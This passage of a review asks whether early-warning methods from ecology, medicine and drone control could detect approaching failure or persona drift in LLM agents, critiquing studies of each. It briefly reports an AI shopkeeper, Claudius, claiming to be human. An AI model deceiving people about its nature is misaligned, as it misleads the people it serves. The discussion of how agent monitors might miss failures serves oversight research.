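The paper's headline improvement, from 24.1% to 39.6%, compares never reasoning with the better of the two triggers in each combination. Most of that gain comes from reasoning on the first two turns. The low-curvature trigger adds 4.5 percentage points, which is useful but doesn't show that it detects approaching failure. The variance trigger casts doubt on the idea that these triggers detect failure, because it fires when the slope is high, and successful runs had higher slopes. In one retail test, a trigger based on whether the agent was about to look something up did almost as well as curvature (39.3% compared with 39.7%). Triggering extra reasoning equally often at random turns would show how much the geometry contributes.

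### Survival with an assigned persona

Studying warning signs also requires knowing when each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) recorded this in 84,540 runs of a task based on the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either wait or eat one marshmallow, which ended the run and counted as failure. If it waited to the end, it received two marshmallows.

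They plotted the results as survival curves, which show the share of runs still going after each step. The share fell from 100% to about 94% at the first step and ended at 82%. The hazard rate, which is the share of remaining runs that end at a given step, was about 6% at the first step and averaged 0.7% per step afterwards.

Playing a child made an agent's odds of eating the marshmallow at any given step 8.65 times as high as when playing an adult, and playing an elderly person made them 5.6 times as high. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the persona instructions, nearly all the agents waited to the end. These figures measure the effect of a role the researchers assigned before the run began. They don't measure persona drift, because a model that eats the marshmallow while playing an impatient child is still in character.

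Risk also developed differently across models. It stayed low throughout for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and was concentrated in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It rose again in the last six steps for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. The paper lists Qwen3-235B under both low risk and early risk, so the groups overlap.

The late rise is the most interesting pattern for early warning. Mixing fragile and sturdy runs, or hard and easy tasks, would make the pooled hazard rate fall, so the risk must have grown in at least some runs. But the prompt told the agents how many minutes had passed, so they may have been reacting to that number rather than to the length of their history. Agents that ate late also cited fatigue more often. Bogdanov and colleagues attribute this to how people write about self-control or to the task itself, not to real exhaustion.

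They also found that agents contradicted themselves more often in late failures (2.8%) than in early ones (0.8%). Contradictions can't yet serve as a warning sign, because they analysed only the reasoning immediately before an agent ate, so we don't know how often agents contradicted themselves and then kept waiting.

### Length or subject matter

The best evidence on whether length alone causes persona drift comes from coding agents. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions and compared 23 models using one that had 9,643 agent steps. They copied the session's context at various points and asked each model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after the coding session it might choose Python. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text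 of equal length.

Another model scored how closely the answers matched the usual assistant style, from 0 to 3. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler, so length alone cannot explain the shift. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the shift comes from the kind of content rather than the history of one project. The drift was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. This is weaker evidence that further length makes no difference, because Ding and colleagues give the context as only about 30,000 characters. That is very little for thousands of steps, so a late copy may not have been much longer than an early one.

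How persona drift changes over a conversation may also depend on the subject. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults' care. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of replies that strayed from the assistant's role rose from 3% in the first tenth of the conversation to a peak of 38% a little past the middle. In sessions on social wellness, it never exceeded 11%. Length is not the only cause of this rise, since people probably discuss different things in the middle of a session than at the start.

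The evidence that subject matter causes persona drift is stronger than the evidence that conversation length does. Length may matter mostly because it gives a conversation time to reach difficult subjects. A monitor that only tracked a model's persona over time could therefore flag a change of topic as a loss of resilience.

Most of this evidence comes from chat or role-play. Ding and colleagues studied the histories of working agents, but measured persona drift with questions unrelated to the work. When models continued the same coding task, the real history made their tool calls more accurate, probably because it contained useful task information. In chat without tools, the same history led models to break formatting rules and write longer answers. Claudius was running a real shop when it claimed to be human, but that was a single episode. None of these studies shows that persona drift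 in a working agent comes before, or causes, a failure at its task.

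## How ecologists and medical researchers detect lost resilience

The studies of agents so far show when behaviour went wrong, but none measured how quickly one agent recovered from the same small disturbance at several points in a run. Ecologists have made such comparisons with microbes and seagrass, and they have a theory of why recovery should slow down before some collapses. The theory takes only a few lines of algebra, which also show how the method can go wrong.

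### The mathematics of critical slowing down

Let x(t) be a system's distance from its usual state at step t, such as how far the algae in a lake are above or below their normal level. In the simplest model, a fixed fraction of that distance survives to the next step and chance adds something new:

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1. The noise averages zero, has the same variance at every step and does not depend on what came before. Suppose a shock pushes the system 8 units from its usual state. If a is 0.5, the distance shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If a is 0.9, the distance is still about 5.8 after three steps. The half-life of a shock is ln(0.5) / ln(a), which is 1 step for a = 0.5 and about 6.6 steps for a = 0.9.

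An observer can estimate a without applying a shock, because the noise constantly supplies small ones. Multiplying both sides of the equation by x(t) and averaging over many steps removes the noise term, leaving the covariance of successive values equal to a times the variance of x. Dividing by that variance shows that a equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between successive values in a series.

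Slow recovery also makes the fluctuations larger, since new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Each step multiplies the existing variance V by a² and adds the variance of the noise. Once the fluctuations have settled to a constant size, V = a²V + noise variance, and therefore:

V = noise variance / (1 − a²)

| a (= lag-1 autocorrelation) | Half-life of a shock | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
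|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 50.3 |

At a = 1 the system no longer recovers at all, and this is where tipping points come in. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, gives the standard equation for a fold, the kind of tipping point at which a stable state disappears. If y is the state of the system and d is how far its conditions still are from the threshold, the equation can take this form:

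dy/dt = y² − d

The system has a stable resting state at y = −√d and an unstable balance point at y = +√d, beyond which y grows without limit. Small displacements from the resting state shrink at a rate of 2√d. As d falls towards zero, this rate also falls towards zero and a approaches 1. When d reaches zero, the two points merge and disappear, and the system leaves its resting state even if nothing disturbs it.

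The gap between the resting state and the rim is also 2√d. In this model, the speed of recovery and the largest tolerable shock therefore shrink together, so a harmless nudge can show how large a shock the system could withstand. However, the warning comes late. Recovery takes only 41% longer than it did at the start when conditions have moved halfway to the threshold, and it doesn't take ten times as long until they have moved 99% of the way.

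### From a formula to a measurement

The formulas apply to distances from the usual state, so an observer first has to estimate that state. Suppose a lake turns steadily greener from April to August. The spring readings will all lie below the overall average and the late-summer ones above it, so neighbouring readings will resemble each other and the autocorrelation will be high, even if the lake recovers from every disturbance within a day. Researchers therefore detrend the data by subtracting a smooth trend, and study what is left. Subtracting a trend that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that make up the signal, while a trend that is too smooth leaves in some of the seasonal change.

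To see whether recovery is slowing, researchers then compute the autocorrelation or variance over a sliding window. With a 28-day window, the first value covers days 1 to 28, the second covers days 2 to 29, and so on. They often summarise the result with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the statistic always rises, −1 if it always falls and about 0 if it has no trend. Masuda points out that nobody knows how high τ has to be to indicate a tipping point, that it can come close to 1 when no tipping point is near, and that it doesn't show how far away the threshold is.

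### Disturbing microbes and seagrass on purpose

A direct test avoids most of this by disturbing the system and timing its return. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, tested cyanobacteria this way. These microbes need light, but their population collapses when light exceeds a critical level. Over a wide range of conditions, the population recovered more slowly from small perturbations the closer it was to that level. The autocorrelation of its ordinary fluctuations also rose, which supports using autocorrelation as an indirect measure. Veraart and colleagues concluded that chance events make it impossible to predict when a collapse will come, but that slowing down could help rank systems from resilient to fragile.

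*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside its cells. Each cell partly depends on sugar its neighbours have broken down, so a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh sugar solution, such as one part in 750 for a dilution factor of 750. Cultures that started out dense enough grew back, and those below a critical density died out. The researchers repeated this at eight dilution factors and found that, as dilution increased, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until, somewhat above a factor of 1,600, no culture could survive. Dai and colleagues pointed out that their experiment did not locate the tipping point directly.

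With the threshold mapped, they tested both senses of resilience in the same system. They added salt for one day to find out how large a shock the yeast could take. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones died out, although they had been stable until then. The researchers measured speed of recovery by following fluctuations in other, undisturbed cultures for five days, using at least 46 cultures at each dilution factor. The autocorrelation time, which is roughly how long a deviation lasts, rose from under two days to more than a week at factors above 1,200. The standard deviation more than doubled. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that other researchers had proposed as a warning sign, did not change systematically.

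The large number of cultures made this possible. Five days of data from a single culture are too few to reliably measure a deviation that lasts a week, but 46 cultures under identical conditions provide enough. Having many cultures also let Dai and colleagues remove trends by subtracting each day's average across all the cultures. Somebody studying one lake or one patient has no such copies, though an experimenter can copy an AI agent. The yeast results compare cultures at fixed dilution factors, so they show that fragile populations fluctuate more slowly, but not that anyone could have warned in time that a particular culture was heading for collapse.

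*Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes a different yeast experiment, in which the population approached the threshold from the other side. The dilution factor started at 1,800, too high for a dense population, and fell to 1,600. Recovery again slowed before the jump, but this time the jump was to a healthier state, so slowing down does not show whether the coming change is good or bad. Recovery speed also depended on the population's current density and was lowest at around 39,000 cells per microlitre. The forecasting method used this density to predict where the population would settle after the jump, so a recovery curve can contain information beyond its total duration.

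Outside the laboratory, slow recovery is harder to interpret. For *Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass*, researchers cleared patches of one or nine square metres in seagrass meadows on the coast of Mauritania. High on the shore, where the plants dry out more, recovery was six times slower than lower down. Even the large patches on the low shore recovered faster than the small ones on the high shore, so patch size alone did not explain the difference. But seagrass might regrow slowly in a harsh place without being near any tipping point. The density of the microbial film on the mud and the build-up of sediment best explained recovery speed, and both vary from place to place.

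### Adding bass to a lake

The best-known field test, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011), took place in two neighbouring lakes. The researchers added largemouth bass to one lake, where small fish dominated, to make bass dominant instead. Bass eat small fish, which eat zooplankton, tiny animals that graze on algae. The other lake, where bass were already abundant, was left alone as a comparison. The first lake started with 39 adult bass. The researchers added 12 in July 2008 and another 30 in June and July 2009, and by late August 2009 the lake also contained almost 1,300 young bass.

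Carpenter and colleagues looked for warnings in the algae, three links down the food chain from the bass, because chlorophyll is easy to measure often and precisely. They compared 28-day windows of daily readings from both lakes over three summers. In the altered lake, chlorophyll's return rate fell close to zero and its autocorrelation rose close to one in July 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. Variance was high for most of the 2009 season and in early 2010. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar levels of small fish, zooplankton and algae. The signals had appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

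That head start is less useful than it sounds. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their warnings came during the transition and that they did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it. They had also arranged almost ideal conditions. They changed the lake slowly compared with the lifespan of algae, measured it often, knew from a model roughly what to expect, and had a second lake under the same weather. With one altered lake and one comparison lake, they could not estimate how often the method gives false alarms.

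A later experiment used the signal to decide when to intervene. *Time scale of resilience loss* reports that researchers fertilised a lake to cause an algal bloom and stopped when rising autocorrelation indicated that one was coming. The gap in autocorrelation between this lake and an untouched one had grown sharply. This shows that people can compute the signal and act on it as events unfold. To show that stopping made the difference, the researchers would have needed another lake that they kept fertilising despite the signal.

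Satellites allow a much broader check of whether autocorrelation and variance track recovery. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* describes a worldwide comparison between how fast vegetation grew back after disturbances and the recovery speed implied by its ordinary fluctuations. The two agreed well enough to count as the first global confirmation that fluctuations reveal recovery speed. Whether slow recovery also signals an approaching collapse is a separate question.

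### Mood and ageing

In medicine, researchers mostly rely on natural fluctuations, since they cannot push patients towards a collapse. *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression* (van de Leemput, Wichers and colleagues, 2014) used emotion ratings that healthy people and depressed patients had recorded several times a day for about a week. Healthy people whose emotions had higher autocorrelation and variance were more likely to become more depressed later. Depressed patients with the same signs were more likely to improve, which fits the finding that yeast also slowed down before a change for the better.

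However, this compared different people. Someone whose moods have always lingered may always have had a higher risk of depression, without their moods ever having become slower to fade. To detect slowing, researchers would have to follow each person long enough to see the autocorrelation rise, and a week of ratings is too short.

In *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience* (2021), Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues combined ordinary blood counts into one index of a person's risk of death, then used repeated tests to estimate how long deviations from the usual level lasted. Recovery time rose from about two weeks at age 40 to more than eight weeks at 90. By extrapolating this trend to ages that practically nobody reaches, they estimated that recovery would stop altogether somewhere between 120 and 150. People become frail and die long before then, so a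 patient's health can fail while recovery is slow but still far from stopping.

### A test on human conversations

A conversation is closer to an agent's run than a lake is, because each turn responds to the text so far. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, asked whether online discussions show critical slowing down before they end in a personal attack. The theory concerns words that two people share but hear differently. One partner says "fine" and means that the matter is settled, and the other hears surrender. Such misunderstandings do little harm as long as the partners keep repairing them, and Litchiowong models the chance q that they will do so:

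next q = σ(β(αq − κ))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, α is the benefit of mutual repair, β is how consistently people choose the better option, and κ is the burden of misunderstanding. The model has a tipping point if αβ is greater than 4. With α = 2 and β = 4, for example, repair collapses when the burden rises above 1.27 and returns only when the burden drops below 0.73. Nobody can estimate α and β from the conversations, so the model shows how a tipping point could arise but doesn't establish that real discussions have one.

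The main test used 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, each at least ten turns long. Of these, 389 ended in a personal attack and 263 stayed civil. A language model trained to recognise emotions estimated the feelings each editor attached to the words they both used. Litchiowong then computed the variance of the gap between the two editors' estimated feelings over a sliding window of five turns, and measured the trend in that variance just before the attack or the end of the discussion.

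The trends differed between the two groups (p = 0.001), but variance fell in both, whereas the theory predicts a rise before an attack. The fall was stronger before attacks, with an average τ of −0.20 compared with −0.05 in civil discussions. Litchiowong's explanation is that variance peaks before the break and drops as the conversation settles into a hostile state. This may be right, but if a rise and a fall both count as evidence of critical slowing down, the test can hardly fail. The autocorrelation of how much the editors' vocabulary differed did rise before attacks, as the theory predicts, and it fell in civil discussions.

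To serve as a warning, the signal also has to come early enough. Litchiowong repeated the analysis without the last turn, then without the last two and the last three. The difference in the emotional gap was clear only when the last turns were included. Without the final turn, its p-value rose to 0.028, or about 0.056 after correction for the number of tests, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Without the last two turns, there was no sign of a difference (p = 0.34). Even these results make the early signal look somewhat stronger than it was, because the estimate of what a word meant to an editor used the whole conversation, including turns that had not happened yet.

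Litchiowong also trained a program to predict attacks from the first 60% of each discussion. Its accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random discussion that ended in an attack above a random civil one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With measures of toxic language, the program scored 0.54. Adding sentiment, differences in vocabulary and measures of slowing down raised this to 0.63 at best, and then adding the emotional gap lowered it slightly. In a second set of 1,169 discussions from Reddit, the variance of the emotional gap did not differ significantly between the groups. Signs of slowing down may therefore give a little information about an approaching break, but far too little to act on in a single conversation.

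### Collapses that give no warning

Some systems fail without slowing down first. A large enough shock can knock a ball out of a deep, steep bowl, and no measurement of the bowl would have predicted the shock. Ordinary noise can do the same if several pushes happen to go in one direction. As Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, noise often acts together with a gradual loss of stability, because random pushes can more easily knock the ball out of a shallower bowl. Slowing down may then indicate a growing risk, but the system can tip at any moment, well before it reaches the threshold.

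A system can also collapse because conditions change too fast. *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems* (van der Bolt and van Nes, 2021) models a population of cyanobacteria that survives a slow change in its environment but collapses when a change of the same size happens quickly. The population has a safe state throughout, but that state moves faster than the population can follow. Measurements leading up to such a collapse may show no period of slow recovery, because the collapse comes from the speed of the change rather than a flattening of the bowl.

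The series may be too short. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, an estimate from 28 consecutive readings has a standard error of about 0.16, so an increase to 0.7 would be hard to tell from chance. Narrowing the error to 0.05 takes about 300 readings. As a system slows down, successive readings become more alike, so each new one adds less information about the size of the fluctuations.

### Noise that looks like slowing down

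A change in the noise can cause a false alarm. By the variance formula, a system with a = 0.5 and a noise variance of 1 has a total variance of 1.33. If the noise variance rises to 3.95, the total reaches 5.26, the same as if a had risen to 0.9 with the noise unchanged. Masuda confirmed in simulations that growing noise can produce a high τ without any tipping point. Lag-1 autocorrelation is safer here because it does not depend on the size of the noise.

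A system's lag-1 autocorrelation depends on whether the noise is itself correlated over time. Weather, for example, tends to stay warm or cold for days. If the system would have an autocorrelation of a under uncorrelated noise, and successive noise values have a correlation of b, its autocorrelation becomes (a + b) / (1 + ab). With a and b both at 0.5, that is 0.8, so an observer who ignored the correlation in the noise would think the system recovers much more slowly than it does. If the weather became more persistent from year to year, the autocorrelation would rise even if the system's resilience had not changed.

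Masuda's method is based on the shape of the increase in variance. Near a threshold, variance should rise faster and faster, following the inverse of a power of the remaining distance, whereas a steady growth in noise might produce something closer to a straight line. The method raises an alarm only when the accelerating curve fits clearly better three times in a row. In 100 simulations of one system with a fold, it detected the tipping point in advance every time, though its estimates of the threshold were often far from the true value. It also requires knowing which condition is changing and by how much, which is easy in a simulation but may be the hardest part in practice.

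Le Penru and colleagues note that recovery can also slow in systems that have no tipping point, and recommend that researchers first establish whether the system has another state to tip into. Otherwise, researchers may use a correctly measured slowdown to predict a collapse that never happens.

### Watching the wrong variable

In a system with many parts, only some combination of them may be losing stability, and an observer who measures anything else sees mostly healthy fluctuations. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) quantify this effect in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* by assuming that the observer's measurement mixes one component that is approaching a fold with another that stays stable. As the distance d to the fold shrinks, the variance of the first component grows in proportion to 1/√d, while the variance of the second stays the same.

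Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when total variance is 50% above its starting level. If it measures only the weakening component, the alarm comes when 44% of the original distance to the tipping point remains. Suppose it also measures a stable component, and the stable component contributes 20 units of variance while the weakening one contributes 1. The total starts at 21 and has to reach 31.5, so the weakening component must grow from 1 to 11.5. That happens when less than 1% of the distance remains, which leaves almost no time to react.

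Measuring the wrong variable can hide the warning signal completely. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also studied a system with inertia, like a heavy ball rolling through syrup. As the system approaches the fold, the variance of its position grows without limit while the variance of its velocity stays constant. Someone who measured only velocity would see no warning. The lack of a warning therefore does not prove that a system is safe, especially one with as many dimensions as an ecosystem or a language model.

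### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Many claims of early warning come from looking back at systems known to have failed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, showed why this misleads. They simulated populations that were not approaching any threshold but sometimes collapsed by chance. In the populations that collapsed, the usual statistics showed warning signs before the collapse more often than they should have. A chance collapse requires a run of pushes in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery, so anyone who studies only collapses will mistake these runs for a loss of resilience.

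In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.67 million answers from 9,401 students in an online mathematics course. They found warning signals in 88.2% of the students and took this as strong evidence of critical slowing down. But they describe the sample as students who had dropped out, and they did not compare them with students who finished. If the signals are just as common among students who finish, they do not help predict who will drop out.

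We can expect many false alarms from this analysis, because it tracked six statistics for each student and counted two extreme values in a row in any one of them as a warning. Two of the six were equivalent, since the return rate was defined as 1 minus the autocorrelation, and both flagged exactly 51.7% of the students. Saqr and colleagues also point out that the warnings clustered late, with only 0.1% in the first quarter of a student's work, but few could have appeared that early because the calculation used a minimum window of 50 problems and the average student solved 178. They later report that 14.5% of the students had early signals without dropping out, which does not fit their description of the sample. Most of these students later scored better.

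Experiments with replicates avoid the selection problem if the researchers keep the runs that survive as well as those that fail. The yeast study did this, and the lake study partly did, because it included a second lake that was left untouched.

### What the method needs

Slow recovery can serve as a trustworthy early warning only under these conditions:

1. The system has a usual state, or a usual path, and the observer can tell how far the system is from it.
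2. The expected failure comes from a gradual weakening of the pull towards that state, and there is independent evidence of a tipping point.
3. Conditions change slowly compared with the time the system needs to recover, and the random disturbances are quicker than the recovery.
4. Deliberate disturbances are small and of equal size each time. If the observer relies on natural ones, their size and persistence stay constant or the observer measures them separately.
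5. The variable that the observer measures responds to the part of the system that is losing stability.
6. The observer has enough measurements before the failure, either from a long series or from many copies of the system under the same conditions.
7. The test includes systems that did not fail, and the researchers choose the systems, the statistic and the threshold for an alarm before they know the outcome.
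8. The alarm comes early enough for somebody to do something about it.

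## Early warning of instability in damaged drones

Unlike lakes and yeast cultures, an agent has an assigned target and is supposed to correct itself while pursuing it. Among the systems in which researchers have tested critical slowing down, machines under feedback control are the most similar to agents in this respect. A drone's controller, the software that flies it, measures the drone's motion, compares it with the planned motion, and adjusts the rotor speeds to reduce the difference.

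This constant correction can hide gradual damage. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) makes the general point that feedback weakens the effect of a fault, which makes the fault harder to detect.

### When corrections make things worse

Suppose a drone is 8 centimetres off course, and at each step its controller corrects the whole error it has measured. If the measurement is up to date, the error disappears in one step. If every measurement arrives one step late, the error goes 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and never settles. With the same delay, correcting half the measured error at each step would still shrink the error towards zero, but correcting more than the full error would make the swings grow.

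Bad measurements can have a similar effect. A damaged propeller vibrates, the vibrations disturb the drone's accelerometer, and the controller reacts too strongly to the false readings. *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026) cites the fatal 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 as an example of faults and poor corrections combining. Faults had built up in the aircraft, and its control systems overcompensated and reacted late.

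In the preprint of this study, van Beers and colleagues checked whether recovery speed and tolerance for shocks decline together in a controlled system. They simulated a weight on a spring and gradually strengthened the controller's corrections towards the point where the system becomes unstable. As they did, lag-1 autocorrelation rose, and the weight could return to rest within 12 seconds from fewer starting positions and speeds. However, they report that the system has no safety margin left at a correction strength of 3, which can't be right because by their own equations it stays stable up to 4.59.

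### Flying with clipped propellers

For the main experiment, van Beers and colleagues cut the tips off one propeller at a time on a small autonomous drone. It completed 50 flights with intact propellers, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15%, each about a minute long. It hovered, flew in circles or moved between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. At 30% damage it could not fly stably. Its rotor speeds oscillated wildly and it shot upwards out of control. This also happened occasionally at 15% damage, during demanding manoeuvres.

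The researchers looked for a warning in the rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's corrections. They took 500 readings a second, subtracted a moving average of three readings to remove slow trends, and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation over a sliding window of 300 readings, or 0.6 seconds. They chose this window so that an undamaged drone would score about 0.5, leaving room for the value to rise. They then took the median for each rotor in each flight. They ran this analysis after the flights, although the method would suit an onboard monitor.

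A randomly chosen rotor median from the flights with 10% damage was higher than one from the undamaged flights 59% of the time. At 15% damage, it was higher 76% of the time. These percentages are equivalent to AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.76 for distinguishing damaged from undamaged readings.

A value of 0.59 is little better than chance for judging a single reading, and even 0.76 leaves a lot of overlap. If the readings in each group followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that went off for 5% of undamaged readings would catch only about 9% of readings at 10% damage and 26% at 15% damage. These percentages are rough because the real readings varied more when the drone was damaged.

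A practical monitor might do better, because most of the increase came from the damaged rotor and van Beers and colleagues diluted it by including the three intact ones. They did so because an operator often won't know where the damage is. The location of the damage also affected the results. At 15% damage, the figure was 0.83 for the rear propellers and 0.70 for the front ones, most likely because the battery sits at the back, so the rear rotors have to work harder. Wind made 10% damage difficult to recognise, since a change in the wind can also raise autocorrelation, but 15% damage was still recognisable.

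None of these 247 flights ended in a crash. Some combinations of damage and manoeuvre sent the drone out of control so often that the researchers could not complete the usual five flights. Because the analysis covers only completed flights, it shows that the indicator responds to damage that brings a drone closer to failure, but not how often a high reading comes before a loss of control. The mix of manoeuvres also differed between groups. The undamaged drone flew around a large box, but no completed flight at 15% damage included this task.

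### A more tolerant controller

Van Beers and colleagues flew a second drone with a human pilot and Betaflight, a controller popular with hobbyists. Betaflight relies less on the accelerometer, so vibrations disrupt it less. Over 120 flights, autocorrelation again rose with damage, but this drone tolerated far more damage than the first before becoming unstable, and could hover with 55% damage.

The second drone weighed 283 grams, compared with 494 for the first, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the software. But the first drone couldn't hover at 30% damage even with a human pilot, which suggests that the software accounted for most of the difference. Inspecting the propellers alone would not have shown how close either drone was to losing control.

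### Choosing the signal and the windows

The 300-reading window was a rule of thumb for one drone. A follow-up paper, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives more general rules. The first is to measure the controller's output or the motors' response, because instability is likely to appear there.

Two earlier theses from Delft University of Technology support this choice. van der Pluijm (2020), in *Early Warning Signals for Loss of Control Prediction of a Damaged Quadcopter*, found reliable signals in a simulated pendulum and a damaged drone, especially when the analysis included how often the motors reached their limits. Altena (2022), in *Quadcopter Loss-of-Control Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to predict when a drone would lose control after being commanded to spin too fast. The commanded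 rotor values gave the clearest warning because they reached their limits before the drone lost control. However, the networks could predict only this kind of failure.

The second rule sets the length of the moving average that removes ordinary steering from the signal:

D ≤ Fs / (4 × Fm)

D is the number of readings in the average, Fs is the number of readings per second, and Fm is the frequency below which movements count as ordinary steering. The follow-up used 500 readings per second and an Fm of about 20 cycles per second. This gives 500 / 80 = 6.25, so the researchers averaged six readings, roughly a quarter of a cycle at Fm.

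The third rule is that the autocorrelation window should contain at least 8 × D readings, which was 48 in this case. At the largest permitted D, this minimum covers two full cycles at frequency Fm. A longer window is better for detecting lasting changes, and a shorter one for detecting brief excursions towards instability. These rules favour fast disturbances, so the moving average may remove the signs of an instability that develops slowly. A longer window only partly solves this problem.

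### A pendulum close to falling

Van Beers and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated pendulum that a controller kept upright by pushing a cart. They multiplied the force that topples the pendulum by a fixed number and ran 100 simulations for each multiplier. The signal was the force on the cart, with an averaging window of 4 readings and an autocorrelation window of 32.

| Toppling force (normal = 1) | Pendulums that fell | Average error in angle | Median autocorrelation |
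|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.17° | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.14° | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.16° | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0.59° | 0.83 |
| 3 | 98% | 31° | – |

The row for a force of 2 is the most useful. The pendulum stayed about as upright as it did at 0.5, so an observer could not have detected a problem from its angle, but autocorrelation had already risen to 0.79. By 2.5, the error in the angle had nearly quadrupled, and an observer could have noticed a problem without autocorrelation.

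The whole rise in autocorrelation, from 0.73 to 0.83, is smaller than the standard error of a single estimate, which is about 0.12 for 32 readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.73. The medians show the trend because they combine many windows from many simulations. Each simulation used a constant toppling force, so the table compares pendulums under different conditions and does not follow one pendulum as it weakens.

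In another experiment, the researchers made the cart lighter, which required the controller to react faster. Autocorrelation rose from 0.70 with a 3-kilogram cart to 0.79 with a 0.2-kilogram cart, at which weight one pendulum in a hundred fell. With a 0.1-kilogram cart they all fell, usually in under a second. When the simulation had no measurement noise, the pendulum on the 0.1-kilogram cart stayed up and could even recover from starting off balance, so the falls came from the controller constantly reacting to small measurement errors.

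### What a reading leaves unknown

The indicator doesn't show how close a system is to failure, as the two pendulum experiments illustrate. At an autocorrelation of 0.79, the pendulum fell one time in a hundred when the cart was light and never when the toppling force was doubled. Even at 0.83, it didn't fall. The indicator also doesn't identify the cause of the instability, so an operator who receives a warning may not know how to respond.

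It also needs a healthy reference for comparison. If a drone leaves the factory close to instability, its usual reading will already reflect that, and it may fail before the value changes noticeably. The reference has to come from similar conditions, too. A normal pendulum on the standard 2-kilogram cart scored 0.74 in one experiment, where the cart started 10 centimetres off centre, and 0.71 in the other, where it started in the right place. This difference is nearly a third of the rise in the table.

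The indicator cannot warn of some failures. If a propeller suddenly breaks off, the drone goes from healthy to unstable without a period of slower recovery. Van Beers and colleagues therefore propose the indicator as an addition to existing safety systems.

Even gradual damage can go undetected if the task is too easy. In the follow-up's real flights, a drone that had lost 14.5% of one rotor's thrust had about the same autocorrelation as a healthy one while hovering. Its autocorrelation rose only when it flew a fast figure of eight, which it still flew accurately. At a loss of 21.5%, the problem was detectable even while hovering. Three of the five figure-of-eight flights at that level ended in a crash, and in the other two the drone repeatedly climbed out of control. Van Beers and colleagues conclude that relaxed flight can reveal whether harder flight would be dangerous. Their results support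 this for the larger loss of thrust, but five flights per condition are too few to show how reliably it works.

### Where an agent resembles a drone

An agent also acts, observes the result and corrects itself. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) describes this loop in control engineering terms, with the harness as the controller. It defines control lag as the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and the correction reaching the model. If a coding agent learns of a failed test ten steps late, it may have built ten steps of work on the faulty code, much as the delayed drone kept correcting an error that was already gone.

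A harness can also make as much difference to an agent as the controller did to the drones. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. But they go too far in attributing error recovery to the harness alone, because in the portfolio takeovers, models working in the same simulation inherited the same bad trades and only some recovered.

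### What does not carry over

Sensors record a drone's state as numbers hundreds of times a second. An agent acts in text, and its steps differ greatly in size. One tool call may list the files in a folder, and the next may rewrite a program. The drone study's 300-reading window covered 0.6 seconds of flight. An agent might take an entire run to make 300 tool calls, leaving no second window to compare with the first.

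The drone's target is also fixed, or at least follows a plan the observer knows. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models AI agents that choose their own tools, wait for results with varying delays and revise their goals as they work. If an agent can change its plan, the distance between its actions and the old plan no longer measures its error, and the observer must again distinguish drift from a justified change of plan.

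Even with a good numerical measure, lag-1 autocorrelation could fall as instability approaches, when it should rise. This happens with the drone whose measurements arrive one step late, if a small random disturbance is added at each step. When the controller goes from correcting half the measured error to correcting 90% of it, the drone comes close to instability and the variance of its error triples. But its lag-1 autocorrelation falls from 0.67 to 0.53, because the error now swings back and forth every few steps. Taking readings much faster than the swings avoids this problem in a real drone, but an agent has no readings between its steps. An agent that keeps making an edit and undoing it could have low autocorrelation while being very unstable.

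### Corrective effort as a possible signal

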